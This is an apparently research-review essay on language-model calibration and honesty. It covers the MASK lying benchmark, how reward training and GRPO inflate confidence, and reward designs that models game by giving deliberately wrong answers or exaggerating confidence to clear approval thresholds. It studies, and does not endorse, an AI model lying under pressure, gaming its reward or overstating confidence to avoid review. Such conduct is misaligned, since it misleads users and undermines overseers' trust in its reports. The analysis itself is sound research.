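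In a medical example, Llama-3.3-70B received figures for three conditions among hospital staff who did and did not work in surgical wards. The figures imply that a worker called Sam has about a 15% chance of burnout, 11% of anxiety and 5% of depression. When asked for the probability of anxiety, the model chose the right option with 99.96% probability. But when completing a sentence that named the condition Sam was most likely to have, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%. It then calculated all three chances correctly, including 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, and still concluded that anxiety was the most likely.

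Mondal and colleagues suggest that these token probabilities could count as the model's credences about the outcome, but that is doubtful in both examples. To continue a story about dice, a model has to predict what a writer would put next, and writers may avoid repeating a number even if they know that each roll is independent. In Sam's case, the model had to complete a sentence naming the single most likely condition, so even a perfect reasoner would put all its probability on one word, "burnout". The 99.08% is therefore the probability that the model would name anxiety, the wrong condition, not its confidence that Sam had anxiety. It may have favored the wrong condition because naming the right one required comparing three probabilities, while the multiple-choice question involved only one probability.

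### When a contradiction counts as a lie

Probes of a model's activations can be more accurate about facts than the model's own outputs. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that in many such cases the probes were better calibrated on questions where the answer was uncertain. The mismatch therefore doesn't necessarily show that the model is lying, although some researchers had drawn that conclusion.

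To identify lies, a researcher needs to know what the model believes when it has no reason to mislead anyone. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this idea, defining lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to accept it as true. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In one conversation, the model gets a "pressure prompt", a realistic situation in which a false answer would serve some purpose, such as writing a press statement for an employer. In others, it gets neutral questions about the same claim. A second model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the answers.

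The researchers ask the main neutral question three times. For yes-or-no claims, they also ask two related questions, whose answers should fit the first if the model holds the belief. If the answers vary or conflict, they record "no belief" and don't count the response under pressure as a lie. This keeps them from mistaking guessing for lying, since a model that answered a yes-or-no question at random would contradict its neutral answer half the time even without pressure.

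Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all since replaced by newer ones. Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in their main comparison was plainly honest in more than 46% of the examples. When models neither lied nor were plainly honest, they evaded the question or had no stable belief. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more.

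As a check on these figures, people labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. In a second check, Ren and colleagues gave GPT-4o its earlier responses and asked it, outside its assigned role, whether they were true. Its answers matched the test's verdicts 83.6% of the time. Its agreement with the test supports the measurement of belief, but doesn't show that GPT-4o meant to deceive anyone when it first replied, since it may only have judged the statements afresh. Instead of measuring intent, the researchers chose situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.

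Later models generally lie much less on this test. Its main score, called honesty, is the percentage of examples in which a model does not lie. On the 500 private examples used for Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72%, the later Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95%, and the top model scores 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, reports 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic describes the later Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its recent models.

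A model can also score high by evading the question or having unstable beliefs. According to Scale Labs, these cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model, so a model could score 100% while giving a straight, honest answer in only two thirds of the examples. Misleading someone by omission doesn't count as a lie either.

Scores also depend on what counts as an assertion. An actor who says "I am the king" isn't lying, because nobody takes the line as a statement of what the actor believes. Many pressure prompts give the model a role, and some directly ask it to write something false. Ren and colleagues count statements made in a role, because a press release written that way can still deceive its readers. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a corrected version of the test that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying, and reports dishonesty rates of 0.67% for Grok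 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives a rate of 71.9% for an older xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1. The change in grading probably explains part of the difference. Training may explain some of the rest, since xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training a model to be honest made it lie less.

### Belief apart from high confidence

None of these experiments tests whether a model has outright beliefs distinct from high confidence. Eikema and colleagues compare wording with a degree of confidence. MASK sorts a model's answers into belief and no belief, but its main check, whether the model repeats its answer, works much like a confidence threshold. If a model answers "yes" to a question with probability p, it gives the same answer three times with probability p³ + (1 − p)³. This is 0.97 when p is 0.99, 0.73 when p is 0.9 and 0.52 when p is 0.8. MASK's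 related questions check whether the model's answers are coherent, but high credences can be coherent too. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) also treats a belief as a single hidden degree of confidence.

A researcher could test for such beliefs with pairs like Buchak's stolen-phone cases. She could tell a model in one conversation that Maria has one ticket in a fair 100-ticket lottery, and in another that a newspaper that is right 99% of the time reports that Maria's ticket lost.

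If the model said flatly that the ticket had lost in the newspaper case but didn't say so in the lottery case, it might just be copying how people talk about lotteries. To test this, the researcher could also give it a longer task, such as planning Maria's budget, and check whether it ignores the chance of a win in the newspaper case but still allows for one in the lottery case. If it did, with the same prize and stated confidence in both cases, the difference would affect its planning as well as its wording.

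## How does reward training distort a model's confidence?

A model trained only to predict text often has well-calibrated token probabilities. If answers it gave a 70% probability were right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by lowering that probability, and long training should remove such easy gains. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extended this argument from single tokens to meanings. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many responses had that meaning. Models from several families, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, were reliably calibrated when they had been trained only to predict text and answered in a word or a sentence, but the versions that developers had trained further as assistants were not.

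Reward training is one of the main differences between the two versions. It can change a model's probabilities as well as when it answers and how it words the answer.

### Probabilities that include the payoff

In reward training, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a model drifts from a reference model, usually the same model as it was before this training. For a given question, let q(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to answer y, p(y) the probability that the new model gives to it, and r(y) its expected reward. Training then tries to maximize

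sum over answers of [p(y) × r(y)] − β × sum over answers of [p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y))]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so the gain from extra probability must be the same for every answer. That gain is r(y) − β × ln(p(y)/q(y)) − β. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

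where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model faces many similar questions with two possible answers each. It gives its first choice a probability of 0.6 and its second 0.4, and it is calibrated, so the first choice is right 60% of the time. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. If β is 0.1, the first choice gets a weight of 0.6 × e⁶, or about 242, and the second 0.4 × e⁴, or about 22. The new probabilities are about 0.92 and 0.08.

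Training raised the accuracy of the model's sampled answers from 52% to 58%, as intended. But its first choice is still right only 60% of the time, so anyone who reads 0.92 as a credence will think the model is much surer than its evidence allows. The distortion grows as β shrinks. The probability of the first choice would be about 0.65 with a β of 1, and almost exactly 1 with a β of 0.01.

Now suppose the developer gives 2 points for the second choice when it is right, because users find such answers more useful. Its expected reward rises to 0.8, and the new probabilities are about 0.17 for the first choice and 0.83 for the second. The model now strongly favours an answer that is probably wrong. As with Olga and Pavel's umbrellas, each probability combines how likely the answer is to be right with how much reward it earns when it is.

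Without the penalty, nothing keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can maximize its expected accuracy by giving a single correct response a probability of 1. (Spreading the probability over several correct responses would score just as well.) They add that extreme probabilities tend to persist when the question changes slightly, even if the change makes the answer wrong. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that in practice, models trained this way can put much of their probability on a single output.

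### When guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages models to bluff, as similar exams encourage students to. A model with a credence of c in its best answer can expect c points from giving it and none from abstaining, so answering gives a higher expected score whenever c is above zero. If someone asks for a stranger's birthday, the model can expect to score more by naming a date than by abstaining, even though it has only about one chance in 365 of being right.

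If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × k

which is above zero only when c is greater than k/(1 + k). The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for a penalty of 3 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9. This is the doctor's threshold from the first section, with a benefit of 1 and a harm of k. Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the main tests and stating them in the question, so that a model knows how sure it needs to be. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for "I don't know" during training also reduces wrong answers.

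When scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering falls to zero. A model that has adapted to this scoring will state a wild guess as flatly as a fact, even if its credences haven't changed, so its assertions reveal little about what it believes.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the incentive. In Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they answered the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

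| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini. With a penalty of one point per error, o4-mini would average −0.56 points a question and GPT-5-mini −0.05. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's accuracy had been lower because it sometimes abstained instead of guessing.

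Kalai and colleagues trace the origin of false answers to learning from text, before any reward training or testing of this kind. They expect a text-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. They argue that false answers survive later training because of the scoring.

It is also unclear how much a public test can influence a model that never trains on it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concedes that the tests do not directly cause false answers. The tests matter because developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods. But a developer can accept a lower score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5-mini. The incentive is more direct in reward training on mathematics and code, where the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

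Kalai and colleagues' results suggest another limit to the argument. If models bluffed only because bluffing raised their scores, they should stop when told that it doesn't. The researchers stated the scoring in each question for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which newer models have since replaced. The models abstained more often as the stated penalty for errors rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative average scores, which is worse than if they had never answered. Either they were too confident in their answers or they kept guessing out of habit when the scoring no longer rewarded it.

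The same study tested whether accuracy scores discourage a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the remedy improved the scores of all four models at every penalty for wrong answers. The researchers acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty, so a model also has to judge how serious an error would be.

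### What human raters prefer

When people score a model's answers, the reward depends on their preferences as well as on the facts. A model can get more reward by dropping its hedges if raters like confident wording, or by agreeing with raters if they like to hear that they are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that training on human preferences rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. This is plausible, but the paper asserts it without measuring what raters prefer.

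Reward training can also make a model overconfident when people have no preference for confident answers. Developers often show people two answers and train the model towards the one they prefer. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, a model that matched them would choose A over B 70% of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, point out that trained models typically favour the preferred answer much more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct.

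Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether rewarding agreement harms calibration. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions with a planted wrong answer. Agreeing with the wrong answer earned 1 point, contradicting it lost 1 point and hedging earned 0.2, with up to 0.5 extra for confident wording. As a control, Sahoo trained another copy on correct trivia answers. Sahoo then measured the token probabilities of the answer letters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about school subjects and moral scenarios.

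Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. The calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the model trained on agreement. A difference at least as large as that between the original model and the one trained on agreement would arise by chance about 38% of the time (p = 0.38).

The training may have been too weak. In a check beforehand, Qwen3-8B corrected the planted error in two of three sampled cases, and the agreement training lasted only 750 steps. The test questions also didn't involve a user. A model could learn to flatter people, or to sound certain to them, without changing the probabilities it gives to the answer letters in an exam. So the result is some evidence against a general loss of calibration, but little evidence of what such a model would tell a user who had already suggested an answer.

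### A side effect of one algorithm

Sometimes the training algorithm, rather than the reward, causes the distortion. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The model stated a probability, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual result. This is a proper scoring rule, so honest and accurate probabilities should have earned the highest reward.

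The calibration error was about 0.04 with two common algorithms, PPO and RLOO. It was 0.29 with a third, GRPO, although the model's accuracy was nearly the same. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation caused the overconfidence.

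To see why, suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8. One reply gives it 0.8 and the other gives it 0.9.

- If the event happens, the second reply earns 0.12 more than the first.
- If it doesn't, the second reply earns 0.69 less.

The second reply's average reward is about 0.04 lower (0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ −0.04), as it should be. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, because in a group of two the better reply always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The overconfident reply now averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and the accurate one −0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.9 and then, by the same reasoning, towards 0.99.

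In a simpler simulation, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO drove every prediction to the lowest or highest probability available. When they removed the division, the calibration error in the gene experiment fell from 0.29 to 0.036. GRPO is widely used to train models to reason, so overconfidence in a model trained with it isn't necessarily caused by reward training in general.

### Measurements before and after

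The best-known comparison, and one of the oldest, is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plots the model's confidence in multiple-choice answers against its accuracy before and after reward training. Confidence closely matched accuracy before the training, in a plot that Kalai and colleagues reprint, but not afterward.

Some loss of calibration is desirable. A text-trained model that has never seen a person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Those probabilities are calibrated, but any date the model names will almost certainly be wrong. If a developer trains it to say "I don't know" instead, its probabilities no longer match the text it learned from, but its answers improve. Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that developers reduce false answers partly by sacrificing this kind of calibration. The loss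 is harmful when a model gives an answer and overstates the chance that it is right, as in the GPT-4 plots.

Later measurements show that the harm varies but can be large. Xiao and colleagues found calibration errors between 0.14 and 0.20 in four open models trained on human preferences: Vicuna-7B, OLMo2-7B, Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B called Tulu. They chose these models for their poor calibration, and left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B because it was decently calibrated in their tests.

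Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. During training on mathematics, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The table compares the model before and after training on mathematics and three programming tests.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics tests, token probabilities | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
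| Five mathematics tests, verbal confidence | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% → 32.0% | 0.482 → 0.393 | 0.634 → 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% → 27.8% | 0.458 → 0.386 | 0.659 → 0.788 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.2% → 94.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.802 → 0.821 |

The calibration error fell in four of the five rows. Ma and colleagues explain that this can happen because an overconfident model gets more answers right, which brings its accuracy closer to its confidence. They therefore also report an error that counts only overconfident answers. For token probabilities in mathematics, this error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. However, by their definition it can't be larger than the total calibration error, which was 0.248 after training, so they must have calculated at least one of the two in some other way.

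The AUROC column is easier to interpret. Reward training made the model worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones in mathematics, and better at it in programming. After training, its verbal confidence in mathematics was barely more informative than chance. The comparison starts from a model its developer had already trained as an assistant, so it doesn't measure how much that earlier training changed the model's confidence.

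Some of the miscalibration that people attribute to reward training may come from reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even text-trained models were no longer reliably calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering. They argue that a model can be calibrated about its answers only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each one, and it often can't do this until it has worked through the problem. Comparing a text-trained model that answers immediately with a reward-trained model that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of reward training and reasoning.

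None of these comparisons covers the leading models of 2026. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Developers publish some results that account for abstention. For example, Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 for a "net score", which gives one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A net score can show that a model guesses too much, but it doesn't measure whether the model had low confidence in its guesses.

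### What rescaling can repair

People often reply that temperature scaling, which Lamb and colleagues used, easily corrects this kind of overconfidence. The method divides all raw scores by one number, which developers choose using questions with known answers. The most likely answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

This correction works well on the first example in this section, where dividing the raw scores by about 5.9 returns a probability that training had raised from 0.60 to 0.92 to its original value. On other two-answer questions with the same rewards and the same β, the same divisor returns an answer that started at 0.70 to 0.69, and one that started at 0.90 to 0.85. The correction fails when the second answer earns double, because training then raises that answer from 0.4 to 0.83, and no divisor can bring it below 0.5.

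Xiao and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of their four models from 0.14–0.20 to 0.06–0.11. It was less dependable on a science test they hadn't used to choose the divisor, where it reduced Vicuna-7B's error from 0.085 to 0.022 but OLMo2-7B's only from 0.133 to 0.116. Sahoo applied a more flexible correction, which can also change the model's choice of answer. The error afterwards was 0.060 for the original model, 0.042 for the one trained on agreement and 0.037 for the control. The original model had the largest error even though it had received neither kind of training, but Sahoo sees the gap between the other two as lasting damage from the reward.

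Rescaling improves discrimination much less, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Temperature scaling always keeps that order when every question has two possible answers, but it can occasionally change the order when there are more. Suppose a model gives 0.69 to its top answer on a question with two options. On a question with four options, it gives 0.82 to its top answer and 0.06 to each of the others. Dividing the raw scores by 2 lowers the two top confidences to 0.60 and 0.55, which reverses their order.

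Rescaling could therefore correct Ben, who gave 0.99 to his right answers and 0.90 to his wrong ones, but it can't help Ada, who gave 0.6 to everything. Ma and colleagues also tried a more elaborate repair, training a small separate network to predict from their GRPO-trained model's token probabilities whether an answer was right. On the mathematics tests, the network's average calibration error was 0.271 and its AUROC 0.575, both worse than those of the token probabilities themselves.

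## Can training make reported confidence calibrated without spoiling the answers?

Rescaling adjusts a model's confidence after training, but does little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer can instead train the model to state the probability that its answer is right, using a reward that depends on both the answer and the stated probability. But the model can then earn reward by choosing answers that are easy to judge, such as a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which is perfectly calibrated.

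### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Written as a penalty, the Brier score is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q. The expected penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Only an honest report minimizes the expected penalty, so the score is strictly proper.

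Some other natural penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the gap itself rather than its square, the expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + (1 − 2p)q. This is a straight line in q, so the penalty is lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. A model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to report 100%.

### Rewarding the answer and the report together

The term p(1 − p) causes trouble when the model also chooses the answer. It is 0.25 for an answer with an even chance of being right and zero for one that is certainly wrong, so a model trained only on the Brier score has a reason to answer badly on purpose. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a point for being right:

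reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (report − outcome)²

With an honest report, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, one with a 50% chance earns 0.25, and one that is certainly wrong earns 0. A report that is off by d lowers the expected reward by d², whatever the answer. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and honestly reporting that chance.

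Not every proper score can replace the Brier score here. Suppose the model gets a point for a right answer plus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A certainly wrong answer reported at 0 earns 0. An answer with a 10% chance of being right, honestly reported, earns

0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + 0.9 × ln 0.9 ≈ −0.23

so the model gains by giving the certainly wrong answer. An honest attempt earns more than a deliberate error only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, and a single point for correctness can't always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for any proper score with a limited penalty, as long as the reward for correctness is large enough.

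They tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that newer ones have since replaced, starting from the version trained only to predict text. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and finally its confidence. The researchers trained one copy on 15,000 mathematics problems and another on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so the model often had to guess.

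| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics tests | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
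| Mathematics | Three mathematics tests | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | Correctness and Brier | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On the kind of question used in training, accuracy hardly changed, calibration error fell sharply, and discrimination improved. The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions, where an average gap of 21 or 25 points is still large.

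Changing the reward improved calibration more than having the model analyse its uncertainty did. When the model trained only on correctness also had to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. On mathematics, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the model trained with the new reward did, with an AUROC of 0.78, but on the five other tests its AUROC was only 0.55. One variant, which first imitated 500 analyses written by a larger model, had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on the five other tests was 43.8%, down from 47.8% before any of this training.

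The reports were not fully coherent either. When the model gave several incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question, its confidence in them often added up to more than 1. This fault was worse in the correctness-only model. Even so, a vote that weighted each answer by its stated confidence was more accurate than a simple majority vote.

### Which rewards can a model game?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out when a reward of this kind gives a model a reason to answer badly. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer reported with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. An honest model with a chance p of being right expects

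p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p)

If the reward is proper, a tiny change in the reported confidence around its honest value p has no first-order effect on the expected reward, so under honest reporting the expected reward grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). Finding a better answer therefore raises the expected reward as long as a right answer gets more reward than a wrong one at the same stated confidence. In a sensible reward, f rises with confidence and g falls, so the gap between them is smallest at 0 and we only need to check it near there.

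Damani and colleagues' reward just passes this test, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the reported confidence is 0. Doubling the Brier penalty makes it fail, because a right answer reported at confidence 0 then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. If the model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 on any question it is more likely than not to get wrong.

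Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with several rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. These are its accuracies:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
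| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones, as we would expect if it was giving up selectively. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That would be appropriate for questions it could not answer, but on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, it gave up on easy problems, about half of which it could have solved.

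A gameable reward doesn't always do damage. On a different set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, even on problems the model usually got wrong. A developer who tested it only on these problems would have concluded it was safe. The log score also became harmless when Tan and colleagues cut its weight to about 0.19, though in theory that weight is safe only if the model can't report a confidence below about 0.5%.

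### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Damani and colleagues' proof describes the best a model could do under their reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that optimum. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. If a model is overconfident but its more confident answers are more often right, a change that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise its confidence, even though calibration requires lowering it.

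The proposed remedy is to reward the answer and the stated confidence separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the text before the marker, and the reward for calibration adjusts only the number after it. This should also remove the incentive for deliberate errors, because the calibration reward no longer influences which answer the model gives.

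On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B trained with separate rewards got 60.8% right, with a calibration error of 0.128. With Damani and colleagues' combined reward, it got 56.5% right, with an error of 0.139. Training on correctness alone got 60.4% right, or 57.4% when the model also had to state its confidence. The combined reward therefore achieved nearly all of the improvement in calibration but lowered accuracy somewhat, most visibly on hard problems. On AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, accuracy was 41.6% with separate rewards and 32.8% with the combined one.

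One possible reason, based on the formula p², is that the combined reward gives the model less to gain from improving on problems it rarely solves. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to a reward for correctness alone but only 0.02 to the combined reward.

Tan and colleagues point out that Ma and colleagues' confidence reward isn't proper. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which blends whether this answer was right with the share of the model's sampled answers to the same question that were right. Suppose the blend is half and half, and a model gets a question right 80% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right. The target is then 0.9 for a right answer and 0.4 for a wrong one. Reporting 0.9 gives the smallest expected difference, because that is the target four times out of five. Squaring the difference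 would correct this, since the best report would then be the average target, 0.8, and the rewards could still be kept separate.

### When the probability is also the choice

Some systems express confidence by giving each option a probability rather than stating it in words, and they use the same probabilities to choose among the options. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (Yuan, 2026) shows that rewarding such a system with the Brier score of the option it picked trains it to pick wrong options.

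Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and two wrong ones 0.3 and 0.1. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error:

- Picking the right option earns 1 − 0.4² = 0.84.
- Picking the first wrong option earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.
- Picking the second earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99.

A low probability is a good forecast for a wrong option, so the least plausible option gets the highest reward. Reward training makes options with above-average rewards more likely, and here the rewards for both wrong options are above the average of about 0.88. With only two options, the rewards are always equal, so the model learns nothing.

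In one run with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, this reward cut accuracy from 63.6% to 11.1% on questions about how positive a text was. Accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 94.8% on identifying what a user wanted, a task the model already did almost perfectly.

A developer can fix this in two simple ways. The first is to train the model to reduce the squared error directly, which adjusts its probability for the option instead of rewarding it for picking that option. The second is to set the reward to the outcome minus the probability, so in the example the right option earns 0.4 and the wrong ones earn −0.3 and −0.1. *SanSi* (2026) explains that, on average, this reward moves a model in the direction that lowers its Brier score over all the options.

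Both repairs prevented the collapse in Yuan's tests. But when correct answers were available for training, neither gave better calibration on unfamiliar kinds of question than ordinary supervised training followed by temperature scaling. *SanSi* reports a somewhat better result for its own model, with a lower calibration error than supervised training in all three runs and about the same accuracy. Yuan's proof doesn't apply to Damani and colleagues' reward, which keeps the stated confidence separate from the probability of choosing the answer.

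### When confidence earns something else

All these rewards assume that the model gains nothing from its report except a better calibration score. Suppose confident reports also earn a bonus of λ times the report, perhaps because human raters like them. Apart from terms that don't depend on the report, the model now maximizes

−(q − p)² + λq

The slope of this expression is −2(q − p) + λ, which is zero at q = p + λ/2. With a λ of 0.2, the best report for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is 70%.

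If this bonus is added to Damani and colleagues' reward, the expected total is p² + λp + λ²/4, as long as the inflated report stays below 1. This total still rises with p, so the model does best by finding the answer most likely to be correct and then exaggerating its chances. Someone who knew λ could correct any report below 100% by subtracting λ/2. But every answer with a chance of 90% or more gets a report of 100%, so those answers can't be told apart from their reports.

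In practice, the extra reward for confidence is more likely to come at a threshold. A company might let a coding agent make a change without review if the agent reports at least an 80% chance that the change will work. Suppose approval adds 0.04 to the agent's reward, and the calibration penalty is the squared error. For a change with a 70% chance of working, reporting 80% raises the expected penalty by only 0.01, so the agent gains by overstating its confidence. At 50%, the increase is 0.09, so the agent scores better by reporting honestly. The added reward and the added penalty are equal at 60%, because 0.2² is 0.04. The agent therefore reports exactly 80% for every change with a chance between 60% and 80%.

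### The credibility trilemma

In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) build a general argument on this conflict by considering an agent that chooses an action, reports its chance of success and may proceed only if the reported chance meets a threshold. They prove that if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the threshold, no agent can always choose the most useful action, report honestly and get approval.

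The proof is short, since an honest report below the threshold doesn't get approval. An agent can manage any two of the three:

- It can choose the best action and report honestly, and accept that a person will sometimes have to step in.
- It can choose the best action and exaggerate.
- It can report honestly and always get approval by choosing safer, less useful actions, if there are any.

The impossibility is therefore not very surprising, and a developer who is content for the agent to ask for help gives up little. The paper is more useful for showing how far it benefits an agent to exaggerate. If the chance of approval rises smoothly with the report, a small incentive shifts the best report by half the value of approval times the slope of the approval curve, divided by the weight on calibration. This generalizes the λ/2 above. If approval depends on the report reaching a sharp threshold,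 the agent exaggerates whenever the value of approval exceeds the calibration penalty for reaching it.

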